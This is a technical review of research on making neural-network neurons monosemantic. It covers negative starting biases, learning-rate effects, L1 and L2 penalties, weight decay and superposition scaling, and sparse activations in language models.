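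In the best of these runs, which had the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons whose ratio r was between 0.9 and the threshold of 0.999. Nearly every feature therefore had its own neuron, but only 513 neurons, about half of the layer, were monosemantic.

Most of the polysemantic neurons responded to most of the 512 features, unlike the shared neurons in the model of Lecomte and colleagues, which represent two features each. Jermyn and colleagues compared the neurons' firing patterns, held some neurons at fixed values and presented several features at once, but could not work out what the most polysemantic networks were computing.

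Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the monosemantic and polysemantic networks were separate minima of the loss, with no path of equally good networks between them. If there were such a path, they argued, the number of monosemantic neurons would probably keep changing after the loss had levelled off, and it mostly did not. They held this view weakly, and based it on the training curves without searching for a path. The number did keep rising when features had unequal frequencies. They attributed this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and have little effect on the loss.

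### Why a negative bias filters out interference

Suppose a neuron's incoming weights point in the direction of "dog". If a dog is present at strength 0.9, the neuron receives about 0.9. It also receives a little from every other feature that is present, because the directions overlap. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64 = 0.125. With eight features present at various strengths, the total interference is around 0.2, positive or negative, whether or not a dog is present.

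A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much the bias matters. On a typical input, the decoder has to output zero for about 504 absent features. If each feature had one neuron with no bias, about half of the absent features would produce small positive outputs, with a total squared error of about 10. A network that always output zero would do better, with an error of about 2.7. With a bias of −0.4, a neuron fires for an absent feature only if the interference is at least twice its typical size, and the total error on absent features drops to about 0.1. The bias also makes the network miss features that are present but weaker than 0.4, which adds roughly 0.2 to the error. Larger outgoing weights can restore the strength of the stronger features, but they raise the error on absent features to about 0.3. These figures assume random directions and normally distributed interference.

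The trained networks had similar thresholds. Jermyn and colleagues examined a highly monosemantic decoder by presenting one feature at a time at increasing strength. When a feature had one neuron, that neuron contributed nothing until the strength reached about 0.4. The output then rose linearly but stayed a little below the true strength. This is sensible because an apparent feature could still be interference.

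A single ReLU neuron can produce only one bend in this line. Some features had two neurons, which added a second bend at a strength of about 0.8. Above that point a feature was almost certainly real, and the output followed its true strength more closely, so the second neuron was not redundant. When features occurred in only one input out of 256, there was less interference, and the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

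### How a high learning rate can produce negative biases

Jermyn and colleagues did not explain why higher learning rates led to more negative biases. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) describe a possible mechanism in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*. They studied a classification task in which one of d input values carries the correct label and all of them contain noise. Their simplified network has a single bias, b, shared by all its neurons, and two outgoing weights, one for neurons that detect positive values and one for those that detect negative values. A good solution has outgoing weights of opposite sign and a negative b that cuts off the noise.

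Early in training, b falls whenever the sum of the two outgoing weights is nonzero, whether positive or negative. With a small learning rate, the sum moves smoothly to zero and b ends close to its starting value. With a large learning rate, each step overshoots, so the sum swings between positive and negative values and b falls further at every swing. As b falls, the neurons become less active and the output becomes less sensitive to the outgoing weights, until the swings die out.

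In an approximation of this network, Ahn and colleagues proved that the change happens abruptly at a learning rate of 8π/d², where d is the number of input values. For 200 input values, this is about 0.0006. Just below this rate, the final bias is close to zero. At 10π/d², it is below −0.087. They saw similar behaviour in ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. In its last convolutional layer, larger learning rates made the median bias more negative and reduced the average activation.

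This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it applies to the feature decoder. Ahn and colleagues analysed plain gradient descent with a classification loss, while Jermyn and colleagues minimised squared error with LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches. The ResNet-18 experiments also did not measure whether the network's neurons were monosemantic.

Random variation between batches may also contribute. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They argue that a high learning rate makes the training loss level off at a high value, which keeps these estimates noisy, and that the noise pushes training towards neurons that are active on few training examples. In a simple linear model, gradient descent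 on the full data did not find the sparsest solution even with large steps, so the noise was necessary there.

Their larger experiments used DenseNet-100, an image classifier with 100 layers, and measured the average share of activations that were nonzero. They counted neurons with almost perfectly correlated activations as one neuron. In the network's final block, the share was typically 50 to 60 per cent with small learning rates and 10 to 20 per cent with larger ones. The larger rates also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the error fell from 60 to 35 per cent in the basic version of the experiment.

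However, a neuron that is rarely active can still be polysemantic. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a neuron that fired for every dog and aeroplane and nothing else would be active on only 20 per cent of the images. The study by Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore supports a link between the learning rate and sparse activity in image models, but does not yet support a link between the learning rate and monosemantic neurons.

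### Starting with negative biases

If monosemantic networks have negative biases, another option is to provide the biases at the start instead of relying on the learning rate to produce them. Jermyn and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Give each neuron a small random bias, as usual, and subtract 1 from it.
2. Apply weight decay to the biases alone. This gradually shrinks them towards zero.
3. Continue the decay as neurons begin to fire and learn from the data.
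4. Switch the decay off for the second half of training.

The decay is necessary because a bias of −1 keeps every neuron from firing at first. The network then outputs zero for every input, and small changes to the weights do not affect the loss, so gradient descent alone cannot train it. As the biases rise, neurons begin to fire on the inputs that best match their weights. Removing the decay later ensures that the finished network is at a minimum of the original loss.

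The shift has to be larger than a neuron's typical input at the start of training. Each feature adds to the variance of that input in proportion to how often it is present, so the input's typical size is proportional to the square root of the feature frequency, ε. With the scaling that Jermyn and colleagues used, it is about √ε, which is 0.125 for a frequency of 1/64, so a shift of −1 is more than enough. A bias that shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step has to halve three times to get from −1 to −0.125.

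They tested this by varying the starting bias at five feature frequencies, from 1/16 to 1/256. When the bias was more negative than about −√ε, between 30 and 50 per cent of neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The exact value made little difference beyond that point. With biases closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly.

When the decoders' biases started at −1, the learning rate no longer mattered much. All the networks became highly monosemantic, including those with very low learning rates, and their losses were about the same as before or slightly lower. The method also worked when features had unequal frequencies, and on the re-projection task it produced roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

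Networks with GELU instead of ReLU needed a more exact starting bias. Monosemanticity peaked sharply at a bias near −1, and the initial weights had to be small enough that the neurons' inputs did not outweigh the bias. Jermyn and colleagues also tried more complicated ways to raise the biases, such as adjusting each one according to how often its neuron fired, but none did better than simple weight decay.

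A more familiar way to make neurons fire less often is to put an L1 penalty on their activations. Jermyn and colleagues compared decoders trained with several strengths of this penalty with one that had no penalty but started with negative biases. The decoder with negative starting biases matched the best L1 decoder on monosemanticity, and its loss was at least as good. The comparison is a little hard to interpret because, according to the text, the L1 networks started with biases near zero, while the paper's list of training settings gives a shift of −1 for those runs.

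If the L1 penalty is too weak, more neurons are polysemantic, and if it is too strong, the network does its task less well. With negative starting biases, the speed of the decay needs care, because fast decay leads to more polysemantic neurons and slow decay makes training take longer. Jermyn and colleagues pointed out that the two methods could be combined.

### The polysemantic neurons that remain

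Even the most monosemantic decoders kept a small group of neurons that responded to many features. In networks whose biases started at −1, this group contained 65 neurons at every learning rate, judging by the number of neurons with positive biases.

The formula for the number of neurons shared through incidental polysemanticity, n²/4m, gives 64 for 512 features and 1,024 neurons. This is close to the size of the group Jermyn and colleagues found with 64 inputs, but the match is a coincidence, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs and the group's size did. The group shrank to 33 neurons when they reduced the inputs to 32, and grew to 130 when they increased them to 128.

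The 65 neurons together add a small correction to each feature's output, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This helps because the monosemantic neurons output nothing for weak signals, but some of those signals come from real features, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. For most features, the correction rose by 0.09 to 0.16 for each unit of apparent strength.

Ideally, such a correction would copy all 512 feature strengths and scale them down. But the network receives only 64 numbers, so a linear calculation can preserve at most 64 independent combinations of the features. Jermyn and colleagues traced the weights into and out of the positive-bias neurons and found a linear map that left some combinations almost unchanged and removed the rest. Dividing 64 dimensions evenly among 512 features gives each 64/512 = 0.125, which is near the middle of the measured range.

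This also explains the positive biases. They keep the neurons active, so ReLU rarely cuts off their inputs and the neurons behave almost linearly. Their combined effect on the output is close to zero. About 64 neurons are enough for the calculation, which is why the size of the group follows the number of inputs. Jermyn and colleagues could not say why the group was always slightly larger. Changing the starting biases did not remove these neurons, because they take part in a calculation that involves every feature. Researchers can still describe what the group does, though no single neuron in it has one meaning.

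### How the number of neurons matters

Jermyn and colleagues trained decoders of different widths, with and without negative starting biases. Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons in both cases. The share of monosemantic neurons was highest when there was one neuron per feature, though it might have kept rising in wider layers with more training.

The effect on the loss depended on whether there were enough neurons for the features:

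| Neurons | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with starting biases near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly worse |
| More than 512 | Better |

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task. When there is at least one neuron per feature, monosemantic neurons suit the decoder better. They also write that they could make networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. Their measurements support this for the narrowest layers, but in layers with 256 or 384 neurons the loss rose slightly. This increase matters because large language models probably have far more features than neurons.

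Increasing the width also requires more computation. Each additional neuron in the decoder needs 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so a layer with 1,024 neurons has about 590,000 weights, compared with 295,000 for 512 neurons. Once there was a neuron for each feature, increasing the width further mostly produced more monosemantic neurons and hardly improved the loss.

To reduce the computation wide layers require, Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training and kept the remaining pattern fixed. Removing even a modest share made the loss much worse, and a narrower layer with all its connections did better for the same amount of computation. Because the connections were removed regardless of how useful they were to each neuron, this failure does not rule out methods in which training chooses the connections.

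### When the method fails

Negative starting biases did not work reliably on the absolute-value task. Several of the 2,048-neuron networks remained largely polysemantic even though their biases started at −1. These networks also had a higher loss than the more monosemantic ones, so the equal losses seen in the decoder are not a general rule. A higher learning rate or slower decay made the method work.

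The likely reason is that features have to settle on their neurons while the biases are still clearly negative. Jermyn and colleagues think the absolute-value task takes longer to learn, so fast decay moves the biases through this range before the network has learned enough. The task is harder in at least one measurable way, since each input combines two lists of features and about 16 of the 512 differences are therefore nonzero, compared with eight nonzero features in a decoder input.

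Rare features cause the same problem. If each feature occurs less often, the network needs more examples to learn it, but the biases still decay at the same speed. In the sparsest decoders, most of the negative bias had disappeared before the loss began to fall. Slower decay restored much of the monosemanticity but required longer training. Some features in a language model are far rarer than any in these experiments, so a decay slow enough for the rarest ones could make training impractically long.

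The method also stops working when each input contains too many features. Monosemanticity was highest when each feature appeared in about 1/32 of inputs, an average of 16 features per input. It fell gradually beyond that, with the main drop around 64 features per input, which is also the dimension of the input. At around 128, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. This happens because a long list of numbers can be recovered exactly from a much shorter one only if few of its entries are nonzero. When too many are nonzero, the network can only estimate them, and a different way of using its neurons works better.

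Jermyn and colleagues called their method "somewhat fragile" and proposed several improvements. The speed of the decay could differ between neurons, or it could depend on how quickly the other weights are changing, so that the biases would not decay before the rest of the network had learned. They did not report tests of either idea. They also proposed a penalty that pulls the biases towards a negative value throughout training, which would make the outcome depend less on timing. In preliminary runs, networks trained with this penalty were more monosemantic than networks whose biases started near zero, but they had not determined how strong the penalty should be.

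### Evidence from real networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether negative starting biases make the neurons of an image or language model more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues expected the approach to work in a broader range of networks whose task is to identify features despite interference. A later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), cites their study only for the finding that wider layers are less polysemantic and need more computation to run.

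The closest evidence comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer. They tried several times to train models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse. In the extreme case, only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They don't mention starting biases when describing these attempts.

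They explain the result with a small example. A model has to predict the next token, and the input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature has a different correct token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Language models train with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. There are two ways to use the neuron:

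- If it fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though no directions overlap. With squared error, which Jermyn and colleagues used in 2022, both arrangements in this example have a loss of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can give the two arrangements equal losses, or even give the monosemantic one a lower loss. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

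The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the model could predict every token perfectly under either loss, so the argument does not rule out monosemantic neurons in a wide enough layer. It also does not rule out a partial improvement in narrower layers. But it does mean that the toy decoders' equal losses are weak evidence about language models, which have a different loss function and probably too few neurons for their features.

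## L1 penalties, L2 penalties and weight decay

Negative starting biases have most of their effect early in training, whereas a penalty acts at every step. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of weights or activations, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Because of this difference, an L1 penalty can align features with neurons, but an L2 penalty usually can't.

### What each penalty does at each step

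Let η be the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. At each step of gradient descent, the penalties change a weight w as follows:

- L1: w ← w − ηλ sign(w)
- L2: w ← w − 2ηλw

At each training step, the L1 penalty removes the same amount from every weight, and the L2 penalty removes the same percentage. Suppose L1 removes 0.001 and L2 removes 0.2 per cent. A weight of 0.5 then loses 0.001 in one step under either penalty, but a weight of 0.05 loses 0.001 under L1 and only 0.0001 under L2. If neither weight helps with the task, L1 brings the smaller one to zero in 50 steps and the larger one in 500. L2 halves both about every 350 steps and never brings either to exactly zero.

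Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as an L2 penalty. The two differ in optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight and so change the effect of an L2 penalty. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, applies the decay separately from this adjustment.

A penalty on activations changes the weights indirectly. Each time a ReLU neuron fires, an L1 penalty on its activation lowers its bias by ηλ and shifts its incoming weights away from the current input. The penalty has no effect when the neuron is silent. So biases fall fastest in neurons that fire often, unless firing helps with the task. An L2 penalty also lowers the bias, but in proportion to the activation, so it has little effect on weak activations. Interference often consists of weak activations, so the L1 penalty is better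 at removing it.

### Why L1 lines features up with neurons

An L1 penalty is larger when a feature is spread over several neurons, as with the copies of a split neuron. If a feature activates one neuron at a strength of 1, the penalty is 1. With two neurons at 0.71 each it is 1.41, and with 100 neurons at 0.1 each it is 10. The sum of squares is 1 in all three cases, so in a hidden layer without an activation function, an L2 penalty leaves all rotations equally good.

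The L1 argument depends on feature sparsity. If two features are both present at a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2 when each has its own neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, their contributions add up on one neuron and cancel on the other, so the penalty is only 1.41. For two independent features that each occur with probability p, the average penalty is 2p with separate neurons and 1.41(2p − p²) after the rotation. Separate neurons have the lower average penalty when p is below about 0.59. Most features occur far less often than that, but an L1 penalty can favour mixing features that nearly always occur together.

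The toy model of Lecomte and colleagues shows what happens during training if we replace the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty of strength μ. This calculation is not in their paper. Without interference, the encoding of feature i changes at the rate

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − μ − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ.

Every weight in the encoding grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the encoding keeps its random initial direction. Its final length is √(1 − μ). Without the winner-take-all dynamic, two features can't become locked onto one neuron. However, each feature remains spread over many neurons, and each neuron responds a little to many features.

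L1 penalties align features with neurons, as monosemanticity requires, but the competition that produces this alignment sometimes leaves two features on the same neuron. Weakening the penalty doesn't help in this model. It slows the competition, but the expected number of shared neurons, n²/4m, doesn't depend on λ. Adding an L2 penalty doesn't help either, because it shrinks all the weights in an encoding by the same proportion, so the neuron with the largest starting weight still wins.

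An L2 penalty can affect individual neurons if the layer has an activation function. With ReLU, we can halve a neuron's incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights without changing the output. Suppose the incoming weights have length a, the outgoing weights have length b, and the bias is exempt from the penalty. For a given product ab, the sum a² + b² is lowest when a = b, where it equals 2ab. The L2 penalty on a neuron is then proportional to its contribution to the output, much as an L1 penalty would be. The L2 penalty can therefore remove neurons that contribute little, but it doesn't ensure that each remaining neuron represents one feature.

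Other penalties target the mixing of features more directly. *Training for Interpretability*, an online essay, tests a penalty on correlations between neurons' activations and a penalty on the entropy of the contexts in which each neuron fires. The correlation penalty has the same weakness as L2. If two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, two neurons that each represent one of them are uncorrelated, but so are two neurons that mix them at 45 degrees. The entropy penalty distinguishes between these cases, but it needs a way to divide contexts into kinds.

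### Weight decay as a control on superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore used weight decay to change how many features a toy model represents. The model resembles Elhage and colleagues' first toy model, with n features and m hidden values, but its features differ in frequency instead of importance. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, at a random strength between 0 and 2, and in many runs pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 1, the tenth most common feature occurs a tenth as often as the most common one.

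Each feature has a list of m weights, Wᵢ, and the model represents the feature well when the length of this list is close to 1. Liu and colleagues added one of two changes to each training step, depending on the sign of the weight decay γ:

- If γ is positive, Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ. This is ordinary weight decay.
- If γ is negative, Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η|γ|(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)Wᵢ. This lengthens Wᵢ if it is shorter than 1 and shortens it if it is longer.

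Liu and colleagues trained models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. After training, most feature lengths were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers counted a feature as represented if its length was above one half. With negative weight decay (γ < 0), the models represented nearly all the features. The researchers call this strong superposition. With enough positive weight decay, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, which the researchers call weak superposition. The change between these regimes was smooth, and the method worked for α from 0 to 2.

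Rare features disappear first, probably because weight decay shrinks the weights for all features at the same relative rate, while training examples strengthen a feature's weights mainly when they contain that feature. The models came closest to one feature per dimension when the decay strength γ was around 0.5. Stronger decay also removed features that the models could have represented without interference.

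### How loss falls with width

In weak superposition, most of the loss comes from the features that the model ignores. If it reproduces the others perfectly, the loss is

L = (4/3) Σ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the ignored features. The factor of 4/3 is the average square of a random strength between 0 and 2. Suppose there are 1,000 features, α is 1, and each input contains one feature on average. A model that represents the 50 most common features has a loss of 0.53. Doubling its width to 100 lets it represent 50 more, but these are rarer, so the loss only falls to 0.41. When α is greater than 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m^(α−1). Other frequency patterns don't generally give a power law.

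In strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. When many directions share m dimensions, their overlaps can't all be smaller than about 1/√m. The squared error from an overlap of this size is proportional to 1/m, so doubling m halves the loss. Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. They fitted the loss to 1/m^k and found that k was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency patterns. Among models with the same number of dimensions, those with stronger superposition had lower losses.

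This rule has limits. About m²/2 directions can remain nearly perpendicular, and any further features overlap more heavily. If a few features are much more common than the rest, training reduces their overlap with other features, and the loss can fall faster than 1/m. In the smaller models, this faster fall occurred when α was above about 1.5, and the exponent k was then roughly 2(α − 1).

Suppressing superposition therefore means the toy model needs much more width to reduce its loss. When α is 1.2, weak superposition gives an ideal exponent of only 0.2, so halving the loss takes 32 times the width, compared with twice the width in strong superposition. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that a language model's parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so a wider model of the same size must have fewer layers.

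### Where real language models fall

Liu and colleagues conclude that real language models are in the strong regime. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and studied the final weight matrix, which has one row per token and converts the last hidden values into a score for each token. Every row had a nonzero length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m.

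Neither observation is a strict test. Any model with more tokens than dimensions is in strong superposition by this standard if it represents them all, and even random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The losses are a more informative test. Liu and colleagues fitted them on four text collections, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. They found that the part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. However, larger models in these families also have more layers, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. They argue that losses due to limited width and limited depth should shrink at similar rates in well-proportioned models, but they had not measured the two separately.

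Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too. However, language models appear to be in strong superposition without the negative γ that the toy model used. This may be partly because they are trained with cross-entropy loss, and partly because m²/2 exceeds the number of tokens. With m = 1,000 dimensions, for example, m²/2 is 500,000, while a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Because superposition lowers the loss, Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas interpretability researchers would want to discourage it.

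The study examines shared directions rather than individual neurons. The toy model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, and weight decay doesn't create one. Removing superposition with weight decay would make the features easier to separate, but it wouldn't assign each feature its own neuron.

### Comparing the penalties directly

The only direct comparison of L1 and L2 penalties for this purpose appears to be a small, unreviewed experiment that an independent researcher published online. It used synthetic data with 8 features in three groups, where features in the same group often occurred together. The network had to compute products and other nonlinear combinations of these features. Each hidden layer had 12 units, which was in principle enough for every feature.

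The experiment varied the starting weights, the noise during training, the penalty on the network's weights, and the activation function. It covered 8 of the 16 possible combinations, with 10 random seeds for each. After training each network, the researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 units on its hidden activations. The main score, called interference, adds up the squared overlaps between the autoencoder's output directions and gives more weight to those with higher assigned importance.

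The headline result was a 17.9 per cent fall in interference after switching from L1 to L2. But that comparison also changed the activation function from ReLU to GELU. The full results allow cleaner comparisons:

| Change | Other settings | Interference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 and ReLU to GELU | Random starting weights, uniform noise | 8.70 to 7.14 | −17.9% |
| L1 to L2 only | Random starting weights, heavy-tailed noise, ReLU | 9.11 to 8.35 | −8.3% |
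| Random to orthogonal starting weights | Uniform noise, L1, ReLU | 8.70 to 8.11 | −6.8% |
| Random to orthogonal starting weights | Heavy-tailed noise, L1, ReLU | 9.11 to 8.30 | −8.9% |
| Random to orthogonal starting weights | Uniform noise, L2, GELU | 7.14 to 6.49 | −9.1% |

Changing only the penalty therefore gave a fall of about 8 per cent, and even this may be due to chance. The baseline score had a standard deviation of 1.45 across seeds. If the other combinations varied by a similar amount, the measured difference of 0.76 between two averages of ten runs would have a standard error of about 0.65.

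The penalties may not have been comparable in strength either. In the comparison that changed only the penalty, the network's training error was 0.0133 with L1 and 0.0032 with L2. An L1 penalty strong enough to quadruple the error could have distorted the features in ways a weaker one would not.

Orthogonal starting weights are lists of weights at right angles to one another, so features begin with no overall overlap. They led to reductions of 7 to 9 per cent in all three comparisons. But two features can still have the same strongest neuron. Suppose "dog" starts with weights of 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5 on three neurons, and "aeroplane" starts with −0.71, 0.5 and 0.5. The two lists are at right angles, yet both features are strongest on the first neuron, with opposite signs. These are the conditions for a lasting collision in Lecomte and colleagues' toy model.

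The larger problem is that the experiment scored the autoencoder, not the network's neurons. Its 16 directions can't all be perpendicular in 12 dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. The average overlap, ignoring signs, was 0.295 in the baseline and 0.263 with L2 and GELU, both higher than the roughly 0.24 expected from random directions. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations poorly, with an average error of 0.93 in the baseline and 1.44 with L2 and GELU. The researcher had standardised the activations, so if these errors use the same scale, an autoencoder that always output zero would have scored about 1. The directions may therefore reveal little about the features in the network. The experiment gives some reason to test L2 penalties and orthogonal starting weights in a better setting, but it doesn't show that either makes neurons more monosemantic.

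### Activation penalties in language models

L1 penalties can make the neurons of a language model fire much less often with little loss in performance. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. They used ReLU in the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a language model's neurons, and added the average absolute activation in these layers, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. They aimed to save computation by skipping inactive neurons.

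In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, each feed-forward layer had 5,632 neurons. Without the penalty, an average of 911 were active for each token. With a coefficient of 0.00002, the average was below 30, or about 0.5 per cent. Coefficients up to 0.00003 raised the cross-entropy loss by less than 2 per cent and had essentially no effect on seven standard tasks. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 0.5 per cent of neurons were active. At 0.0001, the highest coefficient that Cetin and colleagues tried, an average of less than one neuron per layer was active.

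The effect held across model sizes. At the recommended coefficient of 0.00002, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest:

| Parameters | Average task accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Tokens varied widely around these averages. Pieces of web addresses activated few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. Even with the strongest penalty, a small share of tokens activated several hundred neurons.

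Cetin and colleagues did not measure whether each neuron had a single meaning, and sparse activity doesn't guarantee it. Bricken and colleagues had already found polysemantic neurons in models where only one neuron could be active at a time. A network can also lower an L1 penalty on activations without changing what any neuron responds to, by making all its activations smaller and the next layer's weights larger. Weight decay limits this by penalizing large weights. Cetin and colleagues used both an L1 penalty and weight decay, so their results don't come from the L1 penalty alone.

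The activation function may matter too. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) found that an L1 penalty alone produced little sparsity and harmed performance more than combining it with model casting, a later training phase that changes the activation function. In another test, the models used SiLU, a smooth activation function, for the first 4 trillion tokens of training. Adding an L1 penalty during this period gave a similar or worse loss and left the models less sparse after casting. One likely reason for the contrast with Cetin and colleagues' results is that ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input, while SiLU outputs small negative numbers.

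*Sparse MLP Distillation*, a forum post, comes closer to testing whether an L1 penalty makes neurons easier to interpret. Its author trained a wider layer to imitate a feed-forward layer from an existing language model, with an L1 penalty on the new layer's activations. Some of the new neurons copied the original ones, and the author described the rest as "sparse and somewhat monosemantic". Several new neurons could copy the same original neuron, which a reader attributed to weight decay. The earlier calculation for ReLU neurons only partly supports this explanation. Two copies that each make half of a neuron's contribution have the same total L2 penalty as the original, so weight decay would neither create nor remove duplicates.

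The clearest measurements of neurons come from models that use a hard limit on the number of active neurons instead of a penalty. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. After the ReLU, each feed-forward layer kept only its K largest activations and set the others to zero. In their main model, K was 8 and each layer had 8,192 neurons.

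To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, describe the texts that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then used this description to classify 20 other texts, half of which activated the neuron. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over 100 randomly chosen neurons, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
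| No limit, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| No limit, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| No limit, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |

Most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons, since widening the layer without a limit raised the score by much less. The main drawback was that the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the model with 1,024. Across 35 combinations of width and sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

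They also trained a narrower layer, without the limit, to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the narrow layer combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This gives a sense of how much mixing a narrower layer can require, even when it imitates a layer whose neurons are easy to describe.

The scoring method doesn't strictly test for monosemanticity. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could still score well if its description mentioned both. Most of the activating texts produced strong activations, so weaker responses to other features counted for less. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

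Unlike an L1 penalty, a hard limit doesn't shrink the activations it keeps, and it fixes the number of active neurons for every token. It is therefore unclear how far these scores would carry over to models like those of Cetin and colleagues, which can activate several hundred neurons for one token and hardly any for the next. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such scores between a language model trained from scratch with an L1 penalty and an unpenalised model with the same loss.

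## Non-negative activations and topographic penalties

An L2 penalty on activations can favor separate features over rotated ones only if the activations can't be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that under certain conditions the non-negative activations with the lowest penalty give each neuron at most one meaning. They took the idea from the brain, where cells can't fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy. In an artificial network, a ReLU and an L2 penalty have a similar effect.

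### Why mixing becomes more expensive

The theory concerns factors, which are features that always have some value, such as the size of an object. Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/3. Two neurons represent them, and the penalty is the sum of the neurons' mean squared activations.

If activations can be negative, neurons with the values e₁ and e₂ cost 2/3 in total. Neurons rotated by 45 degrees, with the values (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, cost the same. To make the activations non-negative, we have to add a constant to each neuron that cancels its lowest possible value:

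| | Separate neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value before the shift | −1 | −√2 |
| Constant added | 1 | √2 |
| Cost per neuron | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 |
| Total cost | 8/3 | 14/3 |

A mixed neuron needs a larger constant because both factors can reach their extremes at once. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, the total is 8/3 + 2 sin 2θ, so even 5 degrees adds about 0.35. For small angles the increase is proportional to the angle, so training keeps pushing against mixing even when little is left. An L1 penalty acts on small weights in the same way.

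The basic theorem has these conditions:

- The factors are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and the same symmetric range.
- Each activation is a linear function of the factors plus a constant, and is never negative.
- The total variance of the activations is fixed, so the network can't lower the cost by shrinking everything.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only a mixture of the factors. The mixture has to keep the factors at right angles and equally strong. A random mixture does this approximately when it is spread over many inputs. The theorem requires that a linear calculation can recover the inputs exactly from the activations, using weights with a fixed sum of squares. This requirement replaces the one that fixes the variance. The theorem also assumes at least as many neurons as factors, so it doesn't cover superposition. Several neurons may represent the same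 factor.

The condition of linearity matters because a ReLU layer isn't linear. Whittington and colleagues originally left it out of the second theorem, and later corrected the theorem with a counterexample. Let u and v be the two rotated values above. Four neurons with the activations ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) need no added constant and cost only 2/3, although each depends on both factors. The best linear arrangement with equally strong outgoing weights costs 4/3. (This is less than 8/3 because the outgoing weights are larger than in the first example, so the activations can be smaller.)

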